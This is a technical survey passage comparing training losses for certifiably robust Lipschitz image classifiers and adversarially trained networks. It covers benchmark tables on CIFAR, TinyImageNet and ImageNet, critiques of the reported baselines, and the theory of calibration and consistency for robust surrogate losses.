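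Losch and colleagues measured how large the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy can be. They trained 8C2F, a small network with eight convolutional and two fully connected layers, on TinyImageNet with CLL at p = 0.05. Raising ε from 0.15 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy from 44.2% to 32.1% and raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 4.2% to 14.5%. The loss and network stayed the same, so comparing losses at unequal clean accuracy could make almost any loss look better at some radius.

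### Two moons

The first test of CLL used two moons, a toy problem with two classes of points that form interlocking crescents in the plane. Losch and colleagues generated 2,000 points with a gap of 0.3 between the classes, so a perfect classifier can certify every point up to a radius of 0.15. A seven-layer network trained with CLL at p = 10⁻¹² certified every point at that radius. The same network trained with GloRo left some points uncertified, and with larger target radii its boundary flattened almost to a straight line. Networks of SOC layers, which are 1-Lipschitz by construction, certified at most 90% of the points, whether they had 3, 7 or 25 layers.

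Slack also strongly affected CLL. At p = 0.0001 the network was nearly perfect, at p = 0.25 it resembled the GloRo network, and at p = 0.75 its boundary was too simple to fit the crescents.

The SOC networks' low Lipschitz constant, which Losch and colleagues blame for the networks' failure, doesn't itself prevent a perfect result. Half the difference between a point's distances to the two classes is a 1-Lipschitz score that certifies every training point up to 0.15. The failure must therefore come from the loss, the optimiser or the particular layers. Two moons also suits CLL unusually well, because the gap between the classes is known in advance and they don't overlap, so allowing almost no slack does no harm.

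### CLL on photographs

For the image datasets, Losch and colleagues took published networks, replaced the loss with CLL, and adjusted ε and p until clean accuracy roughly matched or exceeded the baseline's. They averaged results over nine training runs per setting. Each table cell gives the baseline's accuracy, then CLL's, in per cent. 4C3F has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The SOC networks have 20 layers, and their baseline loss is cross-entropy with certificate regularisation. The CPL and SLL networks have 85 layers, and SLL's baseline is the AOL loss.

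| Dataset | Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4C3F, GloRo | 77.4 → 77.3 | 59.6 → 61.4 | 40.8 → 44.2 | 24.8 → 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC | 76.3 → 77.4 | 62.6 → 64.2 | 48.7 → 49.5 | 36.0 → 36.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPL | 78.5 → 78.8 | 64.4 → 65.9 | 48.0 → 51.6 | 33.0 → 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 73.3 → 73.0 | 65.8 → 65.5 | 58.4 → 57.8 | 51.3 → 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SOC | 47.8 → 48.2 | 34.8 → 35.1 | 23.7 → 25.3 | 15.8 → 18.3 |
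| CIFAR-100 | CPL | 47.8 → 47.9 | 33.4 → 36.3 | 20.9 → 28.1 | 12.6 → 21.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 46.5 → 46.9 | 36.5 → 36.6 | 29.0 → 29.0 | 23.3 → 23.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 8C2F, GloRo | 39.5 → 39.8 | 23.9 → 25.9 | 14.3 → 16.5 | 9.0 → 10.7 |
| TinyImageNet | SOC | 31.7 → 32.6 | 21.0 → 26.0 | 12.9 → 20.2 | 7.5 → 15.5 |

Two of the paper's figures need correcting. Its main table gives CLL 77.6% clean accuracy on 4C3F, but the nine individual runs average 77.3%, so CLL does not beat GloRo there on clean images. For SOC on TinyImageNet, the paper compares CLL with the better of two baselines, a ten-layer network that scores 21.5% at 36/255, and reports a gain of 3.5 points, but CLL's 26.0% is 4.5 points higher. The reported gain matches a comparison between ten-layer networks, where CLL reached 25.0%.

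CLL's gains over CPL in certified accuracy mostly grow with the radius. The largest is on CIFAR-100 at radius 108/255, where CLL reached 21.5% and CPL 12.6%, at the same clean accuracy.

Random variation between training runs can't explain such a gain, because the standard deviation of certified accuracy across the nine seeds was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 points. But averaging nine runs doesn't reduce the error from the choice of test images, since every run is tested on the same 10,000. If the two networks' results were independent, a difference would need to exceed about 1.1 points near 20% certified accuracy, or 1.4 points near 60%, to be significant at the 95% level. CLL's gains over GloRo and CPL pass this test at every radius, but on the SOC networks, the gains at 72/255 and 108/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 36/255 on CIFAR-100 do not.

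CLL made no real difference on SLL. Losch and colleagues attribute this to the AOL loss that SLL already uses, which is equivalent to CLL when the Lipschitz constant is fixed. The explanation is convincing, but the CIFAR-10 result depends on a baseline that papers report differently. Losch and colleagues list SLL's certified accuracy at the three radii as 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3%, while Lai and colleagues and the LipNeXt paper list 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1%. All three papers give the same clean accuracy, 73.3%, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Against the lower figures, CLL would lead by 0.7, 2.1 and 3.9 points.

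On CIFAR-100, most of SLL's lead over CPL seems to have come from the loss rather than the layer. In their original versions, SLL beat CPL by 10.7 points at 108/255. When both use CLL, SLL leads by 1.9 points and has one point less clean accuracy.

### Were the baselines strong enough?

The comparison is fairest where Losch and colleagues retrained the baseline. Their retrained GloRo version of 8C2F reached 23.9% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 22.4% in the original paper. For a third small network, 6C2F, they used GloRo's published figure of 58.4%. CLL's apparent gain on that network was 2.9 points, compared with 1.8 on 4C3F, where they had retrained GloRo.

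The architecture also differed between losses. The SOC, CPL and SLL networks were trained without last-layer normalisation when the loss was CLL, which reportedly gave a slight edge. The effect was presumably small, since SLL did not improve.

The large gain for SOC on TinyImageNet is the least secure. Nobody had published a result for that network on that dataset, so Losch and colleagues trained the baseline and tried four strengths of certificate regularisation, which changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by at most 0.4 points. Lai and colleagues later trained a ten-layer SOC network with the same kind of loss and did much better:

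| Ten-layer SOC network, TinyImageNet | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate regularisation, Losch and colleagues | 32.1% | 21.5% | 12.4% | 7.5% |
| CLL, Losch and colleagues | 32.4% | 25.0% | 18.4% | 13.3% |
| Certificate regularisation, Lai and colleagues | 37.4% | 26.2% | 17.3% | 11.2% |

The two networks may differ in width and training details, so this is not a controlled comparison. The stronger baseline beats CLL at 36/255 and on clean images, but trails it by 1.1 and 2.1 points at the larger radii. CLL might also improve in the better set-up, but the published gains of up to 8 points on this network probably overstate what the loss contributes. On CIFAR-100 the two groups' SOC baselines agree closely, so the problem seems limited to TinyImageNet.

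### Tightness and the size of the constant

CLL is supposed to work partly by tightening the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Losch and colleagues measure tightness by dividing an empirical estimate of the constant by this bound. To get the estimate, they drew 4,000 pairs of training images, changed both images in each pair by gradient ascent for 1,000 steps, and recorded the largest ratio of the change in a logit difference to the distance between the images. The search may miss a larger ratio, so true tightness is at least the reported figure.

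Tightness rose from 71% to 80% on 4C3F and from 53% to 64% on 8C2F. On 4C3F, this increase alone would have enlarged the certified radii by about 13%, which can explain part of the gain there. But in the 20-layer SOC network on TinyImageNet, certified accuracy at 108/255 doubled while tightness rose only from 81% to 84%, so training with CLL must also have enlarged the true margins relative to the constant.

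The evidence is weaker for the paper's other explanation, that CLL succeeds because it permits a larger steepness constant (1/σ in CLL). On 8C2F, the constant rose from 3.9 under GloRo to 10.6 under CLL. (The paper's text gives 7.3, but the supplement confirms 10.6.) On SLL for CIFAR-10, it also rose, from 6.7 to 10.6, but certified accuracy didn't improve, so a larger constant is not enough on its own.

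### Slack, steepness and the target radius

With ε fixed, adjusting the slack p trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy. On 4C3F, raising p from 0.01 to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 68%. Certified accuracy at 36/255 peaked at 61.9% when p was 0.4, only half a point above the main result.

Losch and colleagues also trained 8C2F on TinyImageNet with 25 combinations of ε and p, one run each. ε = 0.75 with p = 0.005 did slightly better than ε = 0.5 with p = 0.05, and they suggest that a larger target with less slack may bring further gains. The difference is at most 0.4 points, about as much as results vary between seeds. Sorting some of the runs by steepness suggests a different conclusion.

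| Steepness 1/σ | Target radius 2ε | p | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 26.0% | 13.7% |
| 5.3 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 35.1% | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 37.1% | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| 7.6 | 2.0 | 0.001 | 37.2% | 25.9% | 12.0% |
| 8.0 | 1.5 | 0.005 | 37.5% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| 10.1 | 1.5 | 0.001 | 38.5% | 25.5% | 11.1% |
| 10.6 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 39.7% | 25.9% | 10.7% |

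Networks with similar steepness have similar results, even when one target is twice the other. The formula explains why. For an image far inside the target, the sum in

L_CLL = log( 1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp( (2ε − r_i)/σ ) )

is much larger than 1, so the loss is approximately

2ε/σ + log Σ_{i≠y} exp( −r_i/σ ).

The first term is constant and has no gradient, so the steepness σ is the only setting that affects training. At a steepness of 7.4 and a target of 1, an image whose closest rival is at radius 0.42 has a sum of at least 73. Only 12% of the test images reach that radius, so nearly all of them have their closest rival well inside the target radius. On TinyImageNet, training therefore does not reach the target radius, and for ε of 0.5 or more the user is in effect choosing only the steepness.

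The offset matters more when the target is small. The main experiments on 4C3F use ε = 0.15. Raising only the offset, to 0.2, increased certified accuracy at 36/255 from 61.4% to 62.0% but lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

The steepness can also be chosen by calibration. LiST, the method of Chiron and colleagues, adjusts the Lipschitz constant until temperature scaling is no longer needed. Under cross-entropy, a larger constant means a steeper loss, so this choice also selects a point on the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Nothing in the algebra implies that this point maximises certified accuracy at a given radius, so someone who needs certificates at 108/255 would still have to tune for that radius.

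### Certificate regularisation and logit annealing

Lai and colleagues compared plain cross-entropy, certificate regularisation and logit annealing on the same ten-layer network of BRO layers:

| Dataset | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Certificate regularisation | 48.4% | 34.7% | 23.6% | 15.4% |
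| CIFAR-100 | Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| TinyImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Certificate regularisation | 38.5% | 27.1% | 17.8% | 11.7% |
| TinyImageNet | Logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Certificate regularisation raised certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points over cross-entropy, and logit annealing usually added up to another point. The CIFAR-10 comparison covers only two of the losses. There, logit annealing raised certified accuracy over cross-entropy from 62.1% to 63.4% at a radius of 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

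Most individual differences between logit annealing and certificate regularisation are within the sampling error for independent results, but their consistency is more persuasive. Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison with three kinds of layer and up to three widths, 16 pairs in all. At 36/255, logit annealing won 15 pairs and tied one, with an average lead of 0.6 points. At 108/255, its average lead was 0.3 points. The pairs are not independent because they share test images, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be due to luck in training.

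Lai and colleagues chose the loss's temperature, offset and annealing exponent β on a ten-layer network on CIFAR-100, and this uneven tuning biases the results on that dataset in the loss's favour. They reused the same settings on the other two datasets, where the gain over cross-entropy was about as large, so tuning probably does not explain the whole gain.

These comparisons don't separate the contribution of annealing from that of the offset and temperature. Separating them would require a run with β = 0, where the loss becomes the AOL loss, but the ablation of β doesn't include that value.

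For the larger networks, the comparison is presumably between EMMA alone and EMMA combined with logit annealing, because BRONet's first layers and all of LiResNet rely on EMMA. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, first without logit annealing and then with it.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, medium | 80.5 → 81.2 | 68.9 → 69.7 | 56.3 → 55.6 | 42.7 → 40.7 |
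| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, large | 81.0 → 81.6 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 57.1 → 57.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, large | 53.6 → 54.3 | 40.2 → 40.2 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 19.2 → 20.3 |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 40.5 → 41.2 | 26.9 → 29.0 | 17.1 → 19.0 | 10.1 → 12.1 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 48.8 → 49.3 | 36.4 → 37.6 | 25.8 → 27.9 | 17.5 → 19.6 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 47.3 → 47.8 | 35.3 → 36.6 | 25.1 → 26.7 | 16.9 → 18.7 |

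Logit annealing helped most on the datasets with 200 or 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, with 50,000 test images, a 1.2-point gain is about four times the standard error of the difference. The LiResNet baseline there was also strong, because Lai and colleagues retrained it to 47.3% clean accuracy, up from 45.6% in the earlier paper. On CIFAR-10 the effect was mixed, and the medium network lost two points at a radius of 108/255. No single ranking of these losses holds for every dataset and radius.

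The CLL experiments cover architectures only up to 2023. Lai and colleagues' tables contain no CLL result, and Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with EMMA. Judging by older networks, CLL would probably change BRONet's results as little as it changed SLL's, because BRONet already combines logit annealing, a close relative of the AOL loss, with mostly 1-Lipschitz layers. LipNeXt probably has more room for improvement, since adding an offset and temperature to EMMA helped LiResNet and BRONet on ImageNet.

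### From the hinge to a mixed loss in ℓ∞-distance nets

The largest improvement from a loss at a standard ℓ∞ radius comes from an unusual architecture. An ℓ∞-distance net replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

A change δ in the input alters this distance by at most ‖δ‖∞, so every layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ and the certified radius is half the margin. But the distance depends only on the entry with the largest difference, so most gradients are zero and training stalls. The original recipe therefore used ℓp distances, which depend on every entry, and raised p from 8 to 1,000 during training.

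In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that using ℓp distances in training undermined the hinge loss. A layer of ℓp distances with d inputs can have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant as large as d^(1/p). For their six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, the bound for the whole network is about 568. Around test images, they measured an average ratio of output change to input change of more than 120.

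The hinge, max(θ − M, 0), used a threshold θ of 80/255, although a certificate at 8/255 needs a margin of only 16/255. Early in training, the Lipschitz constant was 568, so a margin of 80/255 guaranteed a radius of only 0.07 brightness steps, and an image could satisfy the loss while lying almost on the decision boundary. As p rose, the constant fell and the margins shrank sharply. By the end, only 1.6% of the training images had a margin above θ. The hinge is linear in the margin for the rest, so minimising the loss amounted to maximising their average margin, whatever the intended radius.

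This is the problem of a fixed target with a changing constant, which CLL handles by rescaling. Zhang and colleagues changed the loss over the course of training instead:

L = λ·cross-entropy(s·z) + min( max(θ − M, 0)/θ, 1 ).

The cross-entropy term has a learned scale s and keeps enlarging margins while the network's Lipschitz constant is high. Its weight λ shrinks towards zero as p grows, so the hinge term dominates the loss once the network is nearly 1-Lipschitz. Because the hinge is capped at 1, misclassified images contribute no gradient through it.

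They tested five losses on this network at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. They tuned each loss separately and report the median of five runs.

| Loss | Clean | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy with tuned scale | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy with offset θ and learned scale | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy plus capped hinge, fixed λ | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy plus capped hinge, shrinking λ | 54.30% | 40.06% |

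Cross-entropy with an offset, the loss in this list most similar to the AOL loss and CLL, gained only 1.6 points over the hinge, while the final loss gained 6.8. With the capped hinge alone, without the cross-entropy term, the network performed at chance level, 10%. A fixed λ came close to the best result but was harder to tune, and at λ = 0.005 certified accuracy varied by 2.6 points between runs.

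Longer training accounts for little of the gain. The best network trained for 1,300 epochs, but certified accuracy was still 39.61% with the original recipe's 800 epochs. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so some of the improvement could come from the usual trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

The hinge-trained network had 37.46% accuracy under a PGD attack, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. This is below the new network's certified accuracy of 40.06%, which is a lower bound on that network's robust accuracy. The new loss therefore produced a network that is more robust on these test images, not just easier to certify.

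The gain was smaller at 2/255, where certified accuracy rose from 50.94% to 54.12% and clean accuracy barely changed. At 16/255, certified accuracy rose from 19.28% to 29.04%, but clean accuracy fell from 55.05% to 48.50%. Zhang and colleagues searched for a new hinge threshold for the baseline at both radii, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the gains.

### Dynamic margin maximisation

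Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, add a reward for certified radius to cross-entropy. Like certificate regularisation, it applies only to correctly classified images, but the network's Lipschitz constants can change during training. They replace the smallest r_i with a smooth lower estimate that involves every rival class:

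R_soft = −(1/t)·log Σ_{i≠y} exp( −t·r_i ).

With t = 1/σ, this matches what CLL reduces to for images far inside the target, apart from a constant and a factor, so the two methods push such images in much the same way.

The method also changes the Lipschitz bound. A ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, and the second part has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2. For two layers W₀ and W₁ with a ReLU between them, the bound becomes

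½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖,

which is never larger than the product ‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖. If W₀ doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and W₁ does the reverse, the product is 4 and the new bound is 2.5. Fazlyab and colleagues extend this to deep networks and bound each difference between two logits directly. On their CIFAR-10 network these pairwise constants average 11.3, while multiplying the whole network's constant by √2 gives 23.4.

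The table shows their main results alongside the figures they quote for GloRo and for Huang and colleagues' local bound, in the version that performed best on each dataset.

| Dataset, ℓ2 radius | Method | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 92.9% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Local bound | 96.3% | 78.2% | 55.8% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 96.3% | 88.0% | 63.4% |
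| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Local bound | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | Local bound | 36.9% | 33.3% | 23.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 24.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% |

On MNIST, the new method's certified accuracy was 7.6 points higher than the local bound's at the same clean accuracy, a difference far larger than sampling error. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 3.5 points higher, but its clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower. CLL, on the same 6C2F design, has higher clean accuracy (77.6%) but lower certified accuracy (61.3%) than the new method, so neither method is better on both measures.

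These results don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the bound changed too. A tighter bound at test time would raise certified accuracy without affecting accuracy under PGD. But accuracy under PGD rose by almost ten points on MNIST, so training must have improved the network as well. The tighter bound may have contributed to that improvement by making the radius in the loss more accurate.

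Fazlyab and colleagues' method clearly fails on TinyImageNet. Its certified accuracy is 18.0%, 5.4 points below the best baseline in their own table, and its clean accuracy is 12.9 points lower, yet they describe the result as on par with the state of the art. They acknowledge that pairwise bounds require a lot of computation when there are many classes. TinyImageNet has 19,900 pairs of classes, compared with 45 for CIFAR-10.

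## Margin losses in adversarial training: theory and tests under strong attacks

Margin losses for Lipschitz networks measure an image's robustness by dividing its margin by a known Lipschitz constant. Most networks have no useful bound on that constant, so adversarial training uses an attack to estimate robustness instead. But the network can learn to resist that particular attack without moving its decision boundary much.

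### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for the weights w that minimise the average worst-case loss:

min over w of (1/n) Σ_i max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} CE( z(x_i + δ), y_i ),

where CE is cross-entropy and z gives the logits. For each batch, PGD searches for the δ that maximises the loss, and the optimiser then updates the weights as if x_i + δ were an ordinary training image. If δ really is the maximiser, this gives the correct gradient, because a small change in the weights changes the maximum at the same rate as it changes the loss at that δ. PGD may stop at a lower value, so the training loss can understate the true worst case.

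Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* that fitting the hardest attacked images uses up much of a network's capacity. Several losses therefore treat images differently according to how close they are to the decision boundary.

### TRADES, MART and MMA

A robust error is either an image that the network misclassifies without any attack or one that it classifies correctly until an attack changes the label. TRADES, from 2019, has a term for each kind:

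L_TRADES = CE( z(x), y ) + β · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ),

where p(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term ignores the label and penalises any change in the probabilities within the ball. A larger β usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy.

MART, from 2020, concentrates on images that the network already gets wrong. With x′ for the attacked image,

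L_MART = −log p_y(x′) − log( 1 − max_{i≠y} p_i(x′) ) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · ( 1 − p_y(x) ).

The second term enlarges the margin by lowering the network's confidence in the most likely wrong class. The last factor gives the divergence more weight when the network has little confidence in the true class.

Suppose an attack on a two-class classifier lowers the true class's probability from 0.8 to 0.6. The loss on this image is 0.51 with ordinary adversarial training, 0.22 + 0.55 = 0.77 with TRADES (β = 6), and 1.02 + 0.09 = 1.11 with MART (λ = 5). MART's divergence term is small because the clean prediction was fairly confident.

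MMA, short for max-margin adversarial training, works with the distance d(x) from an image to the nearest misclassified point:

L_MMA = Σ_{correct} max( d_max − d(x_i), 0 ) + Σ_{misclassified} CE( z(x_j), y_j ).

In max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, increasing d(x), the distance from an image x to the nearest misclassified point, amounts to lowering the loss at that point. In practice, MMA finds the smallest change that fools the network, applies cross-entropy to the changed image, and skips images whose distance already exceeds d_max. Each image gets its own radius instead of a common ε.

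MMA uses the hinge loss with an attack's estimate in place of the certified radius. A certified radius is a lower bound on the true distance to the decision boundary, whereas an attack's estimate is an upper bound. MMA can therefore stop increasing the margin of an image that is still vulnerable.

### Weighting images by their margin: GAIRAT and MAIL

GAIRAT and MAIL keep cross-entropy but change how much each attacked image counts:

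L = Σ_i ω_i · CE( z(x_i + δ_i), y_i ).

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced GAIRAT, bases the weight on κ, the number of PGD steps that an image survives before its label changes. With K steps in total, the weight before normalisation is

ω = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2.

With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the network misclassifies from the start, 0.5 for one that lasts five steps, and about 0.00005 for one that survives all ten, so that last image hardly affects training.

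Wang, Liu and colleagues object that the number of steps depends on the path the attack takes. In one of their examples, GAIRAT would have counted an image among the safest because ordinary PGD failed for 50 steps, but a version with momentum and a better step size succeeded at the 15th.

Their alternative, MAIL, uses the difference between two probabilities, PM = p_y − max_{i≠y} p_i, on either the clean or the attacked image. The weight is proportional to

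1 / ( 1 + exp( a(PM − b) ) ),

where b sets which images count as vulnerable and a sets how sharply the weight falls. All weights are equal early in training, when the margins mean little. PM changes smoothly and doesn't depend on the number of steps, but it isn't a distance either. Multiplying all the logits by ten pushes PM towards 1 or −1 without moving the decision boundary.

### Why leads shrink under stronger attacks

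In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked a GAIRAT network after multiplying its logits by ten. The scaling leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the gradient that PGD follows. The networks were trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, and the ℓ∞ radius was 0.031. PGD-20 takes 20 steps, and PGD+ takes 40 steps from each of five random starts.

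| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.62% | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Under ordinary PGD-20, GAIRAT led standard training by 7.0 points. But an attacker can use whichever version of the attack works best, and the lowest accuracies were 43.27% for GAIRAT and 46.08% for standard training, which puts GAIRAT 2.8 points behind. Running PGD for 200 small steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so adding iterations would not have exposed the problem.

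Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on this network, though they expected it to be vulnerable. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal with the CW loss, where GAIRAT scored well below standard adversarial training.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to larger logits, which they say restore the gradient. The gradient's size can't fully explain it, because ℓ∞ PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Its direction probably matters more. Suppose the true class has logit 1, the closest wrong class has 0.8, and eight other classes have 0. Cross-entropy then puts only 22% of its upward push on the closest wrong class and spreads the rest over classes that are much harder to reach. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises that share to 99.7%. GAIRAT probably produces such small logits, because it gives almost no weight to the images on which a network would normally become confident.

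The level-set network had the opposite problem, since its logits were too large. Croce and Hein's DLR loss avoids both.

Leads measured with PGD also shrink under other attacks because PGD often maximises the same loss that training minimised. Training lowers the loss PGD can reach, but another attack may still find errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares attacks on the same networks. One was a WideResNet-28-10 trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the images. Its accuracy was 63.18% under 100 steps with cross-entropy, 60.51% under 100 steps with the CW loss, and 60.04% under AutoAttack. Changing the attack's loss therefore accounted for 2.67 points of the 3.14-point gap between cross-entropy and AutoAttack. A form of cross-entropy designed to limit rounding errors lowered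 accuracy to 60.10%, also in 100 steps, so poor scaling seems to explain most of the weakness of ordinary cross-entropy here.

### Which losses are consistent with robust error

Minimising the worst-case loss might not minimise robust error, even with a perfect attack. The theory mostly covers the two-class case, with labels y = ±1, a score f(x) and a surrogate loss φ(y·f(x)).

Let η be the probability that an image x has label +1. A score a then has expected loss

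ηφ(a) + (1 − η)φ(−a).

Calibration for robust error is a condition on each point. For every x, every η and every tolerance t > 0, there must be some s > 0 such that, if any classifier in the chosen class has an expected loss at x within s of the minimum loss, its expected robust error at x is within t of the minimum robust error.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss, including the hinge and cross-entropy, is calibrated for linear classifiers. A linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1 is robust at ℓ2 radius ε exactly when y·f(x) > ε, so every score between −ε and ε counts as an error.

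The proof uses images whose two labels are almost equally likely. At η = 1/2, the robust error is 1 for scores inside a band around zero and 1/2 for scores outside it. A calibrated loss must therefore have a higher expected value inside the band. But the expected loss at score a is (φ(a) + φ(−a))/2, which for a convex φ has its minimum at a = 0, in the middle of the band. For example, the expected cross-entropy loss is 0.69 at a = 0 and 0.81 at a = 1.

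A non-convex loss such as the shifted ramp loss, min(1, max(0, (1 − a + b)/2)), can avoid this because it stops rising once an image is misclassified by a large enough margin. With ε = 0.5, b = 0.6 and both classes equally likely (η = 1/2), its expected value is 0.80 at a = 0 and 0.65 at a = 1, so it favours scores outside the band. In a two-dimensional illustration with radius 0.1, the best linear classifier under a shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of points within the attacker's reach, compared with 10.4% under a shifted hinge loss, but the hinge classifier made fewer errors on unaltered points.

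Adversarial training applies the loss to the worst point in the ball, which Bao and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extended the negative result to these worst-case losses and to neural networks with one hidden layer. The argument is similar. When η = 1/2, a classifier that outputs zero everywhere minimises any convex, non-increasing worst-case loss but has no margin.

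They also showed that a calibrated loss is not always consistent. A loss is consistent if driving its average over the whole distribution to the minimum also drives robust error to its minimum. Bao and colleagues had claimed that their calibrated losses were consistent for linear classifiers, but withdrew the claim after Awasthi, Frank and colleagues found a counterexample. The counterexample uses points on a disc, labeled by a linear rule, with labels flipped at carefully chosen, unequal probabilities. The original rule still has the lowest robust error, but minimizing any continuous loss leads to a different rule. Consistency for linear classifiers therefore requires assumptions about the data.

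The picture is simpler if the classifier can be any function. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proved that convex losses still fail. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, then found the exact condition. Under mild assumptions, a worst-case loss is consistent for every data distribution if and only if

the minimum over a of (φ(a) + φ(−a))/2 is less than φ(0).

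To see why convex losses fail, suppose both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball of radius R, and the attacker can move any point by up to 2R. Let f be 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker can always move a point to where f misclassifies it, so the robust error is 1 for every n, while a constant classifier has robust error 1/2. As n grows, the worst-case loss still approaches φ(0), which is the lowest value any classifier can achieve when the loss φ is convex.

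The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − a/ρ)), satisfies the condition because the average of its values at a = ρ and a = −ρ is 1/2, while its value at 0 is 1. It equals Zhang and colleagues' capped hinge loss when ρ is set to their threshold θ. Their ℓ∞-distance net stayed at chance accuracy when trained with that loss alone, so a loss can have the right minimum and still be nearly impossible to train with.

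These theorems are weak evidence against cross-entropy on photographs. If an attack causes an error, the true class's probability on the attacked image is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Robust error therefore can't exceed the average worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.69. If differently labelled images are more than 2ε apart, there are classifiers for which that loss, and therefore robust error, is arbitrarily close to zero. The counterexamples require overlapping classes or partly random labels. Bao and colleagues likewise show that convex losses can be calibrated if no image's label is close to a 50/50 chance.

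However, real networks stay far from zero loss, so the bound does little to show which loss gives fewer errors. Later work addresses narrower questions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) examines which data distributions make convex losses fail, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) studies how fast robust error falls as the loss approaches its minimum.

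### Smooth adversarial comp-sum losses

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, tried to turn this theory into a practical training loss. They start from a family that they call comp-sum losses. Let u = Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i − z_y), and define

Φ_τ(u) = ( (1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1 ) / (1 − τ), with Φ_1(u) = log(1 + u).

Setting τ = 1 gives cross-entropy, and τ = 2 gives 1 − p_y, the mean absolute error. Under suitable conditions, the excess classification error is at most √(2 × excess loss) for cross-entropy and n × excess loss for the mean absolute error, where n is the number of classes. The second bound shrinks faster as the excess loss falls, but the factor n makes it weaker when there are many classes. In ordinary training on CIFAR-100, cross-entropy reached 70.93% accuracy, while the mean absolute error reached only 8.99%, partly because it is hard to optimise.

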